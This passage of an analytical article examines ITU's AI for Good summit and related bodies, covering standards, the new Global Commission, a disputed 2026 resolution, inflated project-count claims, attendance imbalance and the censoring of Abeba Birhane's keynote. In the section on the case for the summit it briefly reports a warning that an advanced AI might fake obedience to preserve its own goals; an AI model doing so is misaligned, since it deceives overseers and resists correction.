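Two other standards bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also develop AI standards. Together with ITU and the engineers' association IEEE, they have built a database of over 700 AI standards and technical publications. ITU, ISO and IEC also hold an annual AI standards summit, which adopted a declaration on responsible AI in Seoul in December 2025. A related collaboration has published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes.

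ITU counts more than 470 AI standards of its own, including unfinished ones. Much of the work it lists is about using AI to run networks, broadcasting and smart cities. Resolution 214 called for this work, but the total is a poor measure of how much ITU does to make AI safe.

### The Global Commission

The newest addition is the AI for Good Global Commission, led by President Kagame and Marc Benioff, which first met on 8 July 2026. It has more than 40 founding members. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* names President Alar Karis of Estonia, policymakers from Nigeria, Singapore and other countries, and several technology executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The members do not include the American or Chinese governments or any civil society groups.

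The AI for Good Global Commission states on its website that its purpose is to find "practical pathways" to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. These goals are so broad that it would be hard to tell if the commission had failed to meet them. Benioff was a little more specific before the first meeting, when he told Axios that it would focus on AI infrastructure, on uses in health, education, food security and disaster response, and on trust and safety.

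The new body is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to campaign for internet access. Neither can make rules. Axios doubted that the new body would agree on concrete goals while its members' governments are so far apart on regulation, and thought it might do best at bringing AI to people who are still offline.

The commission has one advantage over the governance sessions, which is that some of its members run companies that build or supply the most advanced AI and could change what those companies do without waiting for a treaty. The commission's stated purpose doesn't require them to do so, but if they agreed to adopt an identity standard for their agents, it would matter more than another summary by co-chairs.

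### What the 2026 conference decided on AI

Resolution 214 came up for revision at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. ITU wanted to do more on AI and had told its Council in March that it had requested additional funding for the work.

The US government proposed prohibiting ITU from any work in support of AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID article that the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski wrote a week before the conference. The proposal would also have removed references to shared concerns and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", even though the resolution is largely about making networks more efficient. Rutkowski describes five other proposals, from African, Arab, European and Asian countries and Australia, as modest.

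This was a sharp reversal for the United States. It had proposed an AI resolution with Canada in *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) and had co-sponsored the 2024 proposal on standards. In 2026 it was also backing Bogdan-Martin for a second term, while trying to rule out a part of her agenda that she had spent two years building.

ITU does not appear to have answered the American proposal in public. The closest thing to a reply is Bogdan-Martin's 2025 foreword, which predates the proposal. In it, she wrote that the question was no longer whether to govern AI, and that ITU's mission was to offer a neutral platform where everyone has a voice.

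The conference ended on 27 November. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists what the delegates agreed. ITU is to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Another item covers AI in smart cities and villages. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 of the 179 member states that attended signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal record of its decisions. The best-known disputes before the conference were about ITU's role in running the internet, which is a separate matter.

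ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so outsiders can't yet check whether the American prohibition is still in them. The published AI priorities don't mention governance, regulation or ethics, but neither did the 2022 resolution, so the omission is only weak evidence that the US got some of what it wanted. The priorities do include standards and skills, two of the three things Bogdan-Martin asked for in 2025.

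The UN Dialogue in New York will go ahead regardless of the revised resolution, because its mandate comes from the General Assembly. But if the resolution includes the prohibition, ITU's place in the secretariat and any further governance sessions at the summit would be harder to justify.

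## Does the summit deliver what she says it is for?

Bogdan-Martin says the summit helps steer AI toward the SDGs and gives every country and every group a voice. There is little public evidence for the first claim, mostly because ITU counts projects and participants but rarely reports what they achieved. The second claim is half true. Nearly every country attends, but most attendees are from rich countries, and companies get far more of the main stage than universities or civil society do.

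### More projects, but doing what?

As evidence of progress, Bogdan-Martin cites the number of AI projects run by UN agencies, which ITU lists in a regular directory. She counted 281 in her foreword to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* (2023). The next edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024), listed 408, a figure ITU later gave as 406. *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) listed 729.

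ITU released the figure of 408 at the 2024 summit, where Bogdan-Martin told the audience that it was "twice as many as last year". The rise from 281 was actually 45%, as the directory's summary correctly states. She may have had an older edition in mind. UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence* describes one, apparently from 2021, with 226 projects, and 408 is nearly twice that. The rise to 729 a year later was much closer to a doubling, at about 80%.

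| Edition | UN bodies covered | Projects | Projects per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 | about 260 | 7.2 |
| 2021 (apparently) | 40 | 226 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 40 | 281 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 408 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 53 | 729 | 13.8 |

The editions are only roughly comparable. ITU's *UN activities on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed more projects, from fewer agencies, than the edition that apparently followed it. Since 2022, the number of UN bodies in the directory has grown by a third. If each body had still listed seven projects, the 2024 edition would have had about 370, so the newcomers explain perhaps a fifth of the increase in projects. Most of the rest comes from agencies listing more projects each.

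Some of that growth must be real, since nearly every large organisation took up generative AI in these years, but some probably comes from how the projects are recorded. Agencies report their own projects, and ITU attributes part of the variation to staff changes and to how thoroughly agencies report each year. When an agency sends no update, ITU reprints its old entry, as it did for seven of the 47 bodies in the 2023 edition. Finished projects stay in the directory too, and made up 22% of that edition.

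But even a perfect count of projects wouldn't measure results, because a project counts as one whether it helps a million farmers or only produces a report. The most common outputs are software tools and reports. The latest foreword includes applications that keep meetings running smoothly in its list of the UN's useful AI work. These may well save money, but improving meetings was not the purpose of AI for Good.

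The directories allow a weak test of steering, because each lists the goals that get the least attention. In 2022 these were clean water, clean energy, responsible consumption, life below water and life on land. ITU suggested that agencies might be using the exercise to find and fill gaps, and noted that hunger had come off the list since the year before. The same five goals were on the list in 2023 and, according to UN DESA, the UN's department of economic and social affairs, were still there in 2024, although the total number of projects had more than doubled by then.

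The share of projects with any partner, inside or outside the UN, has also fallen, from almost two-thirds in 2022 to nearly 60% and then nearly 45%. The number of projects with partners grew, though, and some agencies may have left the question blank. The falling share is still a disappointing trend for a summit that is supposed to match people who have problems with people who have solutions.

### Can AI speed up 70% of the targets?

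Bogdan-Martin's 2024 claim that AI can accelerate progress on 70% of the SDG targets comes from a study of digital technology in general. The *SDG Digital Acceleration Agenda* (2023), written by ITU and the UN Development Programme with the Boston Consulting Group, concluded that 119 of the 169 targets would benefit from digital technologies. It covers machine learning but also ordinary mobile phones, and its examples include mobile money, telemedicine and online property registers. In a speech that July, published by ITU, Bogdan-Martin attributed the 70% to "digital solutions like AI", which is closer to what the study found.

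ITU and UNDP also checked whether lower-middle-income countries that improved digitally between 2010 and 2020 made more progress on the SDGs. The fifth of these countries whose digital infrastructure grew fastest gained 5.9 points on a 100-point SDG index, and the rest gained 4.2. ITU and UNDP warn that this doesn't show causation, because a growing economy can improve both. The comparison also doesn't show whether AI helps, since they measured infrastructure by internet use and by phone and broadband subscriptions.

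Her number is plausible, though. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) used expert judgement and published evidence to assess how AI specifically could affect each of the 169 targets. They found that AI could help with 134 of them (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These total 193, so at least 24 targets are on both lists. One is ending extreme poverty, because AI can find poor areas in satellite images but can also raise the qualifications people need to get a job.

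When Vinuesa and colleagues weighted the evidence by how well it suited the question, the share of targets AI could help fell to 71%, and the share it could hinder fell to 23%. Bogdan-Martin could have cited this AI study for almost the same figure as ITU and UNDP's 70%, but she would have had to mention the harms. ITU and UNDP warn that digital technology can multiply inequality, but their 70% counts only the targets that stand to benefit.

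AI may also do nothing for a target that it could help with. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that much of their evidence comes from laboratories, small datasets and prototypes. A later systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, looks at uses that people have adopted. About 44% of them relate directly to the goal on industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27% to the goal on health. None relates directly to the goals on poverty, gender equality, clean water, clean energy or life on land.

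### What became of the projects?

ITU does not appear to have published an evaluation of what became of the projects and start-ups the summit has supported, which would be the obvious way to show that it makes a difference. Bogdan-Martin started a review of the agency's AI work in 2025. According to ITU's 2026 report to its Council, staff mapped more than 100 activities and considered which to expand, keep or close. The criteria named in the report are strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and resources, and do not include whether an activity had helped anyone.

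ITU's publications on impact are mostly catalogues. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025) describes 160 uses of AI, chosen from 234 submissions. Healthcare has the most entries, with 27, but 20 are about 5G mobile networks, compared with 11 for education and six for farming. This mix seems to reflect the priorities of a telecoms agency more than those of the world.

Some of the work sounds useful. ITU has an AI tool that maps where people live out of reach of emergency alerts sent to mobile phones. It has results for 33 countries, and ITU is training regulators in places such as Somalia and Madagascar. If a government put up a phone mast because of the map, and people then got a cyclone warning in time, that would be the sort of result to report. But the map is part of a wider UN programme on early warnings, so it might well exist without the summit.

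The start-up competition wouldn't be very hard to evaluate. ITU could check three years later which of the start-ups that pitched still exist, how much money they have raised and how many people in poorer countries use their products. Comparing the firms that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed out would give a fair idea of what the competition added. Success stories can't show this, because a firm like Bioniks might have fitted the same bionic arms without the summit.

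### Who comes and who speaks

In her 2024 keynote, Bogdan-Martin said she wanted "every country and every voice" to count in the making of AI rules. The summit does well on the number of countries represented, with at least 169 in 2025, but much worse on the mix of people attending. According to AI for Good's slides, 79% of that year's participants came from developed countries and 21% from developing ones, where most of the world's population lives. Women made up 41% of participants. The imbalance between developed and developing countries is partly due to the location, since Geneva is expensive to visit and already full of diplomats and UN staff. Offering travel grants or occasionally holding the summit elsewhere would be a fairly cheap way to reduce it.

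The main stage also had few speakers from academia and civil society in 2025. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote that year. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) counted 82 people on the main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. The other 37 presumably came mostly from governments and international organisations. The balance may have been better in the smaller rooms, where most of the summit's speakers appeared, but the organisers use the main stage for the people they most want the audience to hear.

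These numbers seem inconsistent with ITU's own publications. In the 2023 directory, UN agencies worked with universities on 20% of their AI projects and with companies on 17%. ITU and UNDP also wrote that national digital programmes need civil society's credibility and expertise "most crucially" of all, which is hard to reconcile with three speakers out of 82.

The 2026 summit gave developing countries time to speak. *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland* (Richardson, 2026), an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, puts attendance at about 4,000 and describes the event as mainly a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off robots and applications. But it also reports that Pakistan's Shaza Fatima Khawaja complained of imbalances in talent, data and computing power, and that Zambia's delegate set out six measures to help developing countries benefit, including finance and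 a share in governance. A Kenyan contributor said more bluntly that principles alone don't reach the clinics at the end of the line.

It is less clear whether these speeches lead to anything. At the same summit Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, proposed a global AI fund. Robert Kirkpatrick had suggested one at the first summit, nine years earlier.

### The dispute over Birhane's keynote

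Birhane's talk on 8 July 2025 was called "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". By her account, she sent the organisers an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. About two hours before she was due on stage, they told her to either cut the talk or turn it into an informal conversation without slides.

She then went through the slides with the organisers one by one. She says she removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". Goudarzi, who interviewed her that week, writes in *AI for good, with caveats* (2025) that she also removed a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to drop one that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that it didn't single those companies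 out. When she still refused, they told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later.

The talk Birhane gave was still very critical. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she accused Microsoft and Google by name of working with governments that enable war crimes. She called on the UN to end its partnerships with such companies, and some of the audience seem to have applauded. She also said that letting her speak was "a good start". The transcript and the official video both lack the opening minutes, and she says the organisers never told her why.

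The news site Coda Story reported that ITU responded that speakers were welcome to share "their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society", but did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from ITU had contacted her or apologised. She has put both versions of her slides online, so anyone can see what changed. Her account is the only evidence of the negotiation itself, but ITU has had the opportunity to dispute it.

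Birhane concluded that ITU wants to protect business and not people. Another possible motive for most of the cuts is that ITU, a UN agency whose members include Israel, may have wanted to keep the war in Gaza off its stage. That would explain the deleted place names and the change from "genocide". It doesn't explain the Meta slide, which wasn't about Gaza, or the offer to let the war crimes slide stay if enough other logos diluted it. Those look like attempts to spare particular companies embarrassment, or to spare ITU their complaints. Neither motive excuses the organisers for raising the matter two hours before the talk, when they had had the slides for a week.

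No published account ties Bogdan-Martin personally to the decision. Birhane blames "ITU representatives and Summit organisers" without naming anyone. But Bogdan-Martin runs the secretariat, so it is reasonable to expect her to explain what happened or to publish rules on what speakers may say. She called for inclusive governance in her own keynote on the same day.

### The case for the summit

Other participants found the summit more than a sales pitch. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, interviewed two of its fellows after the 2025 summit. Abigail Aryaputra Sudarman, who runs an Indonesian AI association, highlighted a panel with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and took from it the warning that an advanced AI might fake obedience to preserve its own goals. Branka Panic, the founder of the think tank AI for Peace, chose a keynote by the researcher Sasha Luccioni on how AI harms the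 environment. So the organizers do let critics on stage, including some who think AI could be catastrophic. Going by these cases, they seem to stop tolerating criticism when a speaker names the companies or governments at fault.

Panic also complained that the programme had sidelined peace, leaving people like her to raise it in side events and workshops. Birhane made much the same point to Goudarzi about SDG 16, the goal for peace, justice and strong institutions. That goal is among the most popular in ITU's directory of projects, but an agency can claim it for work on courts or public administration unrelated to war.

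The best argument for having so many companies at the summit is that they build the AI systems. Officials and academics could agree on everything without changing how a chatbot answers a question in Kiswahili. Bogdan-Martin plainly agrees. In her 2023 foreword, she wrote that it was up to "the UN and tech communities" to show that they could develop AI responsibly. ITU and UNDP add that funding for the SDGs falls about $4 trillion short each year, a gap that governments are unlikely to fill without private investors.

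This is a good reason to invite companies, and even to court them. It is a weaker reason to give them 37 places on the main stage and civil society three, and no reason to edit a critic's slides on the companies' behalf. If the summit invites Microsoft and Meta to influence what they do, they need to hear from people who think they are doing it badly.
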